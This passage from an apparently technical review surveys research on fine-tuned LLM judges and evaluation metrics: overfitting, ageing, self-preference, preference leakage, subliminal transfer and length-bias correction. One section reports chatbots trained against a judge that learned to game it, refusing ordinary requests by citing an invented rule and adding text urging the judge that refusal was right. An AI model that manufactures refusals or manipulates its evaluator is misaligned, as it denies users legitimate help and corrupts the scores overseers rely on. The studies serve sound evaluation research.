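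The results in the table also depend heavily on where the test labels came from. Prometheus matched GPT-4's labels better than the prompted GPT-4 did, but GPT-4 beat all four fine-tuned judges on the two human-labelled sets.

All four judges had difficulty with conversations of several turns, scoring between 48.7% and 55.2% accuracy on MT-Bench, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4. (These figures include ties, unlike those for *Self-Taught Evaluators*.) They did worse on LLMBar's four adversarial sets, where the wrong answer is more polished or longer. Their accuracy there ranged from 16.5% to 46.8%, while GPT-4's ranged from 64.2% to 76.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so the judges often chose the wrong answer because it looked better.

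Huang and colleagues then instructed the judges to apply a single criterion. When checking summaries for factual errors, Auto-J was right 53.1% of the time and Prometheus 44.5%, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4. Restoring the judges' original, general instructions hardly changed the results, which suggests that the judges were not using the criterion. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had destroyed the judges' ability to follow instructions. But in their own safety test, Auto-J chose the safer answer 86.9% of the time when instructed to judge safety, up from 71.8% with its general instructions.

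The evidence from prompting techniques was mixed. JudgeLM and PandaLM did not explain their reasoning before the verdict when prompted to. Adding worked examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on the PandaLM test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but it also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%, so the drop wasn't specific to fine-tuned judges.

Huang and colleagues argue that such judges have become task-specific classifiers overfitted to their training data. As evidence, they trained three new models on each judge's data: a 7-billion-parameter model that generates its verdict as text, the same model with a classifier instead, and DeBERTa, an encoder about a twentieth of the size. These models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3% on the JudgeLM test. DeBERTa was far behind only on the Auto-J test, probably because many of those texts exceeded its input limit. On the Prometheus test, the three models' scores correlated with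 each other at 0.95 or more, but with GPT-4's scores at only about 0.63.

These results are good evidence that the large model's ability to write text added little on the familiar task. They are weaker evidence of overfitting, because three students that had all averaged out the same random errors in the labels would also agree closely. The failures on new formats and criteria are better evidence of overfitting.

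The judges were still useful on familiar material, which their uncertainty helped to identify. Huang and colleagues measured how widely a judge spread its probabilities over possible outputs, subtracted the same measure for the model before fine-tuning, and sent GPT-4 the half of the examples on which the judge was less confident. This raised JudgeLM's average accuracy across four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached when it judged every example.

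### Broader training data

The problem may lie in narrow training data rather than in fine-tuning itself. Huang and colleagues point out that research on instruction-following models stresses variety, while developers of judges usually train on one task with one prompt. Auto-J, which was trained both to compare answers and to score them individually, did best on the other projects' tests. But it was also larger than JudgeLM and PandaLM and was trained on human labels.

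In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, training a judge only on pairs about safety raised its RewardBench safety score from 69.2 to 87.0 but lowered its score for difficult chat from 58.9 to 55.4. Pairs about mathematics produced the largest gain in reasoning. Each source of pairs mainly helped with requests like its own, so a judge for all kinds of requests probably needs several sources.

More varied training data can also make up for a smaller model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* drew its pairs from more than 40 public sources, and its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, compared with 71.2 for the same team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model, which trained on about 80,000 pairs. The new model also had a newer base and better-checked labels, so variety alone doesn't explain the result. None of these studies changed the variety of the data while keeping the number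 of examples, the labels and the model the same.

### Newer generators and unseen questions

A judge may get worse as chatbots improve, even if all its training labels were right. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers. Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response from the same generator, so the judge couldn't succeed by recognising the better generator's style. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the training examples, but the known answers determined which verdicts were right, so wrong labels couldn't explain a drop in accuracy on newer chatbots' responses.

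Singh and colleagues divided the generators into a weak group, which solved 17–26% of the mathematics problems, and a strong group of mostly newer models, which solved 42–50%. They trained one set of judges on the weak group's responses and another on the strong group's responses to the same questions. The table shows results on the strong group's responses to mathematics problems that no judge had seen in training. A verdict counts only if it is right whichever of the two responses is shown first, so random guessing would score 25%.

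| Judge | Untrained | Trained on weak generators | Trained on strong generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.1% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.0% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on outdated responses scored 4 to 8 points lower than those trained on current ones. They were still far better than untrained judges, and kept roughly 75–87% of the benefit of training on current responses. These figures are for the training method that generally worked best, in which judges learned both to imitate correct judgments and to prefer them to incorrect ones. Judges trained by imitation alone gained at most 2 points from newer responses, but were much less accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, the two judges tested gained 3 and 4 points from newer responses.

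Singh and colleagues also report how much each judge's accuracy fell from the weak group's responses to the strong group's, and treat this as a measure of how future-proof the judge is. This comparison is harder to interpret, because accuracy fell by 3.2 points for the Llama judge trained on weak generators but also by 3.0 points for untrained Llama. Strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot, so part of the drop is unrelated to outdated training.

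Judges trained on strong generators also performed well on the weak group's older responses. They scored 0.9 points lower, 2.1 points higher and 2.9 points lower on these than judges trained on the weak group. A team that retrains its judge for new chatbots therefore loses little when it re-evaluates old ones.

Giving an old judge further training worked less well than retraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues gave the judges trained on weak generators a shorter round of training on strong ones, and say this nearly closed the gap for two of the three. Their raw scores don't support this for unseen questions, where the extra round recovered about half of the gap for Llama, about a sixth for Mistral and none for Ministral.

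New questions could lower a judge's accuracy more than new generators did. Judges trained on strong generators scored 65.2%, 67.3% and 81.3% on new responses to questions from their training data, but 59.3%, 60.9% and 71.1% on unseen questions. Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets of questions, so training must have caused the difference. The judges may have remembered the answers to some problems, which would make checking a new solution much easier. If so, a developer who tests a judge on new answers to its training questions will overestimate its accuracy on unseen ones.

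The weak and strong groups were only about one model generation apart, so a judge used for several years could lose more accuracy. If the judge was trained on LLM labels, the LLM that supplied them may also make more mistakes on newer models' answers.

### Using a trained judge as the reward

None of these tests uses answers written to please the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a generator learns to maximise a judge's score. The teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 training examples. The student judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some learned to output only the score. The reasoning students also learned to reproduce the teacher's written reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning to predict the teacher's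 score.

Students with and without reasoning agreed with the teacher almost equally well on ordinary answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures this agreement, was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter student without reasoning. It was 0.86 for a reasoning student with 4 billion parameters and 0.89 for one with 8 billion.

Liu and colleagues then used each student to train three small chatbots. Each chatbot wrote eight answers to each request, the student scored them, and training made the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward was the student's probability-weighted score. At intervals, the teacher scored the chatbot's answers to 1,000 new requests.

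When students gave only a score, their scores climbed to nearly 9, while the teacher's rose at first and then fell sharply. The chatbots had learned to give answers that the student overrated and the teacher didn't. Larger students delayed this but did not prevent it. A penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot did not prevent it either. Giving the 14-billion-parameter student a list of criteria written by the teacher for each request raised its agreement to 0.90, but the teacher's scores still fell sharply.

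With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning students, the teacher's scores also kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. By the teacher's scores alone, this would have looked like a great success.

The answers themselves were useless. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of them from the chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern throughout. The chatbot refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them, and added text telling the judge that refusing was right. This led the teacher to give high scores, even though its instructions already warned against attempts to manipulate the score. Adding warnings about this specific trick did not fix the problem.

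The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The small Llama chatbot scored 89.6% on its creative writing requests, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but 39.1% on its difficult prompts. Another version, trained with a student that compared pairs of answers, used similar deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. The chatbots built on the two Qwen models did not score this high.

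Learning the teacher's reasoning seems to have been essential. Reasoning students trained to predict the teacher's scores without first learning from its reasoning led to the same collapse as students without reasoning. Students trained on shortened versions of the reasoning also did worse. A likely explanation is that the full reasoning made the student a closer copy of the teacher, including its weaknesses. Training the chatbot on the student's scores could then teach it to exploit a weakness in the teacher. The teacher's scores could not reveal this, because the same weakness would inflate them.

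Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on deceptive answers, updating their instructions during training, or combining several judges. The two judges that were fooled, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are both from OpenAI, and the study did not test whether the same trick would fool judges from other developers.

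## How the teacher's biases reach the student and the results

A teacher's biases can distort an evaluation even if nobody trains a chatbot to exploit them. A student metric learns them from the labels, as it learns any systematic error. A generator may also have trained on text from the judge's own model family, so that the judge favours its answers. In two experiments from 2026, a judge's labels or scores changed a model's preferences on subjects that the scored texts never mentioned. There is good evidence that metrics learn bias from labels and that judges favour related generators, but the 2026 experiments did not involve metrics.

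### Students that prefer their teacher's writing

Language models often prefer their own answers, and choosing a stronger teacher does not reliably reduce this bias. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models. They had two other models score the answers and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They then measured how often each model chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. The method relies on the two models' scores to identify answers of equal quality, although three experts' groupings matched the method's on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample.

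Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a student inherits this preference. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations for about 3,400 pairs of chatbot answers, including answers by GPT-4 itself. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs and trained a second copy of Mistral on its output.

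One test used pairs from MT-Bench in which GPT-4 had written one of the two answers. People preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while GPT-3.5's student preferred it 66.5% of the time and GPT-4's student 75.3%. Bias may not explain the whole gap between people and GPT-4's student, because the human figure appears to count ties against GPT-4, and a judge that makes fewer random errors than people will choose the generally better model more often. The gap of nearly 9 points between the two students is better evidence of bias, because they differed only in their teacher and were about equally accurate on MT-Bench as a whole.

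The other test, OffsetBias, pairs answers that GPT-4 made bad on purpose, for example by going off topic or adding factual errors, with better answers from other models. GPT-4's student chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for GPT-3.5's student. But Mistral scored 32.2% before any training, and guessing would score 50%. The test therefore measures a general bias toward polished answers as well as a preference for GPT-4's style.

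The written explanations seem to transmit much of the bias. Liu and colleagues repeated the training using only pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had given the same verdict, so the two students' data differed only in the explanations. GPT-4's student still did worse on OffsetBias, scoring 18.0% against 23.0% for GPT-3.5's student. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts contribute too, because the gap had narrowed from 8.7 points to 5.0. However, it narrowed because GPT-3.5's student got worse, and on a second training dataset the gap widened from 6.1 points to 7.3. A metric trained only on scores may inherit less of this bias, but Liu and colleagues did not train one.

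### Correcting the labels with a second model

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, AGDe-Judge, which adds a cheaper assistant model with no special preference for GPT-4's writing. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen 2.5 7B as the assistant.

The method starts by removing doubtful verdicts. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4, and a separate model, Llama 2 7B, trains on 1,000 pairs on which the two agree. This training raises the probability that Llama gives to the preferred answers and lowers the probability of the others. Each pair in the full dataset then gets a margin:

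margin = log(new probability / old probability) for the answer labelled better − the same quantity for the answer labelled worse

If training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 4 and lowers that of the worse one by 3, the margin is 7. AGDe-Judge keeps pairs with a margin above 5, so it drops those whose labels the consensus only weakly supports.

GPT-4 tended to praise features of its own style, such as citations and depth, and students trained on its explanations could miss that an answer was off topic. To correct this, the assistant next lists severe flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to account for them. Finally, the student trains on the remaining verdicts and the new explanations.

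The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks (Preference-Bench, MT-Bench, RewardBench, Arena-Human, UltraFeedback and JudgeLM) and accuracy on OffsetBias. It also shows how often the student chose GPT-4's answer in the pairs where people chose it 62.8% of the time.

| Source of training labels | Six benchmarks | OffsetBias | Chose GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained Mistral) | 61.8% | 32.2% | – |
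| GPT-4 | 74.4% | 18.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.7% | 26.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen | 75.0% | 36.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, mixed | 73.7% | 19.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4 and Qwen, mixed | 74.7% | 33.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4, filtered by margin (Qwen as assistant) | 76.2% | 20.4% | 70.9% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 | 77.1% | 39.1% | 68.7% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen | 77.1% | 37.3% | 69.4% |

AGDe-Judge reduced the bias on both measures and improved average accuracy by nearly 3 points over GPT-4's labels alone. With either assistant, it was best or tied for best on three of the six benchmarks. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the student chose GPT-3.5's answers 66.1% of the time, slightly less than people did (68.0%), so the method did not replace the teacher's bias with one towards the assistant.

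The student still chose the deliberately bad answer in about six out of ten OffsetBias pairs. Using labels from Qwen alone was simpler and came close, scoring 36.0% on OffsetBias. Average accuracy was also slightly higher than with GPT-4's labels, so a developer might do well just by choosing a different teacher. Liu and colleagues did not check whether Qwen's student overrated Qwen's own answers.

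The results also depend heavily on the margin threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the chosen threshold of 5 gave 39.1% on OffsetBias, compared with 27.7% for a threshold of 0 and 23.9% for a threshold of 10. A team with no human labels would not know which threshold to use. All the experiments used GPT-4 as the teacher, so the size of the bias may differ for other teachers.

### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

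Many models favor certain surface features, and a student can also learn this bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five of these features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (agreeing too readily with the user). For each feature, a model rewrote answers to 100 questions to contain more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

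Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judgments with those of four reward models, which are metrics that score chatbot answers for use in training. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. On average, a feature's correlation was −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. But people liked lists nearly as much as the models did.

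Prompted judges had similar preferences. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The judges also differed greatly from people on length and vagueness. Labels from a teacher like this would pass its preference for flattery on to the student.

The bias can also grow during training. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when just one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured that answer only 54.4% of the time. The reward models developed a strong preference for jargon from this weak pattern. One reason may be that a metric has to score one of the two answers higher. If two answers differ only in jargon, a metric that has learned a 54% preference for jargon will give the answer with jargon the higher score every time.

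Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the training labels as human preferences, but the data combines several collections, some of them partly synthetic. The experiment therefore shows that a metric can magnify a surface pattern in its labels, but not that LLM labels cause more magnification than human labels do.

### Generators trained on the judge's own text

A judge can also be unfair because of what the generators were trained on. Developers often fine-tune small chatbots on a large model's answers, then use the same model to judge the chatbots. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this inflates the scores.

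In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. Pairs of copies then answered questions from two chatbot benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For each pair, the two large models that had written the copies' training answers judged which copy did better.

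The leakage score compares the win rates that the two judges give the same copy:

leakage = (win rate from the related judge − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

Suppose the copy trained on GPT-4o's text wins 60% of comparisons against the Gemini copy when GPT-4o is the judge, and 40% when Gemini is. GPT-4o's figure is 10 points above the 50% average, so the leakage is 10/50, or 20%. The same calculation for the Gemini copy also gives 20%, so the final score, which is the mean of the two, is 20%.

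Li and colleagues distinguish three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the training text: they can be the same model, one can have learned from the other, or they can belong to the same family. The table gives the scores for Mistral copies trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's text.

| Relation between judge and source of training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
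| Source had trained on the judge's text, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Source had trained on the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5) | 2.8% |

If the two copies are equally good on average, a score of 23.6% means a win rate of about 62% from the related judge and 38% from the other. This gap is easily enough to change which copy appears better. Passing the text through an intermediate model barely reduced the effect, so a judge may favor a related generator without the developer knowing that the two are related.

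The effect also depended on which models Li and colleagues compared. Scores were between 16% and 28% for pairs that included Gemini, but close to zero when the judges were GPT-4o and Llama. Those two judges could still share a bias, because the score involves no human judgments and only detects differences between the judges. If both overrate the same style, the score will be near zero.

Style seems to explain much of the leakage. The judges were generally no better than chance at recognising answers from copies trained on their own text. But a small BERT classifier correctly identified which of the three models' text a copy was trained on 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain recognisable patterns. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and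 changing the wording lowered it to 11.2%.

Leakage rose with the share of a model's text in the training data, and there was no safe threshold. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the copies learned from the large models' preferences between answers instead of from their text, probably because a choice between two answers carries less of a model's style than text does.

Li and colleagues count a judge as related to another model if it was trained on that model's output, as many students are. However, their experiments tested the opposite case, in which the generator was trained on text from a model that had learned from the judge. Liu and colleagues found that metrics trained on GPT-4's labels overrate GPT-4's own answers, so such metrics probably also overrate chatbots trained on GPT-4's text, but neither study measured this.

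### Search engines that rank with the judge

In search evaluation, a system under test can include the judge that evaluates it. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the consequences in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, using the top 60 search systems from a 2024 contest. They sorted each system's results by grades from UMBRELA, a prompted judge that grades how relevant a document is to a query. They then scored the sorted results twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades, using NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents come first.

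Before the sorting, UMBRELA and people ranked the systems similarly, with a Kendall correlation of 0.84 and about 8% of pairs of systems in a different order. After the sorting, the correlation fell to 0.63, and 18% of pairs were in a different order. Among the top 20 systems, the correlation was only 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades.

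The inflated scores are almost guaranteed, because a list sorted by UMBRELA's grades is in the best possible order according to UMBRELA. The sorting also improved the systems' scores from human judges, so it is reasonable to use a model like UMBRELA inside a search engine, but developers then need something else to evaluate the engine. A student metric that closely reproduces UMBRELA's grades would have the same problem.

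Judges may also favour rankers that merely resemble them. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) compared rankers based on language models with a "perfect" ranking built from human relevance labels. The table shows NDCG over the first ten results on a 2019 dataset.

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Built from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |
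| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 |

The judge scored both rankers above the ranking that was best according to human labels. Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards rankers based on language models. However, any judge that disagrees with people about relevance will mark down a ranking built from human labels, and this judge agreed with people only moderately (a kappa of 0.46). The rankers may have made many of the same mistakes as the judge, in which case the scores would still be misleading.

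The same study found no preference for machine-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents, then rescored the human-built ranking using the new versions. The score went from 0.883 to 0.868 on the 2019 data and from 0.818 to 0.825 on the 2020 data, and neither change was statistically significant. Style probably has less influence on judging whether a document answers a query than on judging which chatbot answer is better.

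### Traits passed on through number lists

Researchers had already shown that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on text that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. Two studies from 2026 tested whether a judge can pass on a trait without writing any of the training text.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5 7B write five continuations of a number sequence for each prompt. A second copy of Qwen, instructed to love a particular animal, acted as the judge. For each continuation, they calculated how much this instruction raised or lowered the probability the judge gave to the numbers. They labelled the continuation with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected, then trained the first copy on these pairs.

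They also trained a model on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and asked both models 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The model trained on the normal labels gave the judge's animal a higher probability on 82% of the questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. The labels therefore changed the model's preference for cats and lions, even though the number sequences contained no references to animals.

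In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B on a judge's scores instead of preference labels. The models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and each list's score was the probability that a judge biased towards one animal assigned to it. Kim and Choi compared pairs of training runs whose judges were biased towards different animals. They tested 48 combinations of model, list type, animals and method of biasing the judge, and excluded two because the models broke the list rules too often. In 17 of the remaining 46, the model's preference moved detectably towards its judge's animal.

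The judges' scores slightly reflected their preferences. A judge instructed to love an animal favoured invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and the instruction also affected which sizes of number it preferred. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the effect disappeared in both combinations they tested. Judges that preferred harsh or rude answers also led Qwen to describe its own manner as harsher or ruder.

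However, the effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. Kim and Choi sampled written answers in twelve combinations, and the animal the model named shifted in only two of them. Given the number of tests, these two results could be due to chance.

The effect also seems to depend on a close match between judge and model. Both studies used the same base model for the two roles in their main experiments. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model with 8 billion parameters. Both studies also used the judge's internal probabilities instead of written verdicts. When Magistrali and colleagues simply asked the judge to choose between two sequences, the results for cats, lions and pandas fell to 0%, 12% and 34%, so the preference mostly moved in the wrong direction.

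Neither study trained a metric. A small metric usually starts from a different base model than its teacher, and it outputs a score, so it cannot name a favourite animal. The teacher's labels might still affect how the metric scores texts about certain subjects, but these experiments do not establish that.

### Mixed teachers, new instructions and balanced examples

Mixing labels from two teachers helps only if the second teacher has different biases. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, adding GPT-3.5's labels to GPT-4's barely changed the student's accuracy on OffsetBias, while adding Qwen's raised it from 18.2% to 33.5%. But the student trained on the mixture with Qwen still chose GPT-4's ordinary answers 72.6% of the time, much more often than people did. Training a separate student on each teacher's labels and averaging the two students' weights worked better than mixing the labels. With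 Qwen as the second teacher, this raised average accuracy to 76.8%, but the merged student still chose GPT-4's answers 72.8% of the time.

Developers can also change how the teacher judges. Yang and colleagues had models compare answers on one quality at a time instead of overall, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Li and colleagues tested other changes with GPT-4 as the judge, using human-labelled pairs in which a model trained on GPT-4's text had written one answer. They measured bias as the rate of errors that helped the related model minus the rate of errors that hurt it, which was 17.8 before any changes. Bias did not fall when they added a prompt against it (18.3) or paraphrased the answers (18.7). Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6, and adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

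Another option is to add training examples that break the link between a surface feature and quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the worse one. After the reward models were trained on these pairs, their disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

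However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These increases may be partly chance, since people judged only 100 pairs per feature. But they make sense, because the reward models had scored lists about as favorably as people did and flattery slightly less favorably, so training them to score both lower moved them away from human judgment. A developer should therefore check that a metric overvalues a feature before correcting for it.

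### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Suppose a metric wrongly rewards both long answers and a confident tone. A generator that trains against it may mostly learn to write more, because that is the easiest way to raise its score. If the developer then penalises length, the generator can still raise its score by sounding more certain.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained Llama 3.2 3B to maximise a reward model's score. They ran the training four times with no length penalty and four times with each of two penalties, which subtracted different numbers of points for every 100 tokens.

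| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct, with ROC-AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both to change. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, so overconfidence may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

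A correction can also reduce a bias on average but fail for individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how a reward model's scores usually vary with answer length and subtracts that pattern. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before.

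Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot always distinguish a successful bias correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows every answer's true quality. This is because the outcome depends on the generator that later trains against the corrected metric. They recommend using the metric to train a generator or select answers, then measuring how length, confidence and flattery change. None of the 30 published papers on bias correction that they reviewed reported enough to rule out a shifted bias.

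This risk is greatest when a metric serves as a reward or chooses the best of many answers. It is lower when the metric only scores finished texts, because the generator cannot adapt to the scores.

### Why a panel keeps its members' shared errors

A majority vote among several teachers can remove errors they make independently, but not errors they share. Suppose three teachers vote on each summary, and each mislabels 20% of summaries. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of summaries. Now suppose all three mislabel the same 10% of summaries, and their other errors are independent. Each teacher's error rate is still 20%, but the majority is wrong on 13.1% of summaries. Adding more teachers that share these errors could not bring this below 10%.

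Shared errors do more damage when a developer keeps only unanimous labels. In this example, about 1.5% of the unanimous labels would be wrong if the teachers' errors were independent, but nearly 14% would be wrong with the shared errors, because every summary that all three teachers mislabel passes the filter. A student would then train on these mistakes as if they were the most reliable labels.

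Dietz and colleagues suggest using several judges and excluding the vote of any judge related to the system under evaluation. This should reduce the advantage of related generators, although developers often do not know what a generator was trained on. Dietz and colleagues also warn that models from different companies share much of their training data, so even apparently unrelated judges may have similar preferences. For example, the three judges that preferred flattering answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so a panel of all three would probably prefer them too.

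## Testing a metric with few or no human labels

Even without human ratings, a developer can check whether a metric gives lower scores to texts that someone has deliberately made worse. This check can expose a bad metric, but a metric that passes may still disagree with people. Measuring that agreement requires at least a small sample of human labels, and researchers have developed several ways to get more information from a small sample.

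### Ranking metrics by the damage they notice

Garland and Berger could only test whether their judge distinguished intact sentences from randomly damaged ones. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) describe a graded version of this test in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. They start from a reference text, such as a correct answer or a professional translation, and have an LLM rewrite it at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). For example, summary A of the bridge article reports that the council voted to close the bridge for repairs from May to August. A level-0 version would say this in other words, a mid-level version might get the months wrong, and a level-5 version might say that the council voted to sell the bridge. The damage level serves as the label, so nobody has to score the texts.

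Eigler and colleagues then use Spearman correlation to measure how consistently each metric's scores fall as the damage increases, and rank the metrics by the result. To check this ranking, they also rank the metrics by their correlation with human scores, on datasets that have them. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is the meta-correlation. Suppose four metrics have correlations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 with damage, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 with human scores. The rankings differ only in the order of the second and third metrics, so the meta-correlation is 0.8. But the best metric's correlation with human scores is only 0.5. The damage test can help a developer choose among metrics, but it can't show whether the chosen one agrees with people closely enough to be useful.

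The table gives meta-correlations for two of the three LLMs that Eigler and colleagues used to damage texts. Llama 4 Scout's prompt included worked examples, and Qwen 3 30B's did not.

| Task | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, Czech | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions, Slovak | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Answering questions, Ukrainian | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Answering questions, English | 0.30 | 0.87 |
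| Summarising news, English | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Translation, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Translation, English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Translation, English–Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The method worked well for Czech and Slovak answers and poorly for two of the three translation pairs. The figure for Czech–Ukrainian is high partly because ROUGE, a fixed metric that counts shared words, discards Cyrillic letters by default. It therefore fails on Ukrainian text, and both rankings put it near the bottom. A milder form of this problem may affect the other results. Eigler and colleagues included each of their seven metrics in several settings, and BLEU did worse on both tests the longer the word sequences it counted. Two rankings can therefore agree well because both put the same clearly poor metrics at the bottom, even if they disagree about which metric is best.

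The meta-correlations for Icelandic were no better than those for Czech, although Eigler and colleagues suggest that metrics are easier to tell apart for languages with less data, such as Icelandic, because translation quality varies more. They suggest that English–Czech is difficult because the competing translation systems are all good.

The choice of LLM also matters. On the English questions, the meta-correlation ranged from 0.21 to 0.87 depending on the model and whether the prompt included examples, and a team without human ratings would not know which combination to trust. Rewording the prompt made little difference, but Eigler and colleagues tested this only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well. For English–Hausa and Xhosa–Zulu translation, Llama 4 Scout reached just over 0.5, and Qwen did notably worse. Eigler and colleagues acknowledge that a new language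 or task may still need a small set of human ratings to check the method. A developer testing a student metric should probably also damage the texts with a different model from the teacher, since the student may be unusually good at spotting the kinds of error its teacher writes.

A metric's score should also stay about the same when only the wording changes. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures both properties with LLM rewrites. Sensitivity is the share of texts whose score falls after a rewrite that makes them worse. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after a harmless rewrite, such as swapping in synonyms. A developer needs both numbers because a metric that gives every text the same score has a stability of 1 but a sensitivity of 0. Harmless rewrites that vary in length could also reveal a student that has learned to reward long texts.

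### Agreement between two models

Developers without human labels can't assume that two LLMs are right because they agree. Ding and colleagues tested this on 160 sentences from generated answers, 40 from each of the four datasets in their audit of attribution metrics. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each judged whether the cited evidence fully supported each sentence. The models' kappa with each other was 0.83, but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47.

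If both labels were equally common, these figures would mean that the models agreed with each other on about 92% of sentences and with people on about 74%. Keeping only the verdicts on which the models agreed would then raise agreement with people only from about 74% to about 76%. We can calculate this because when two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them matches the human label.

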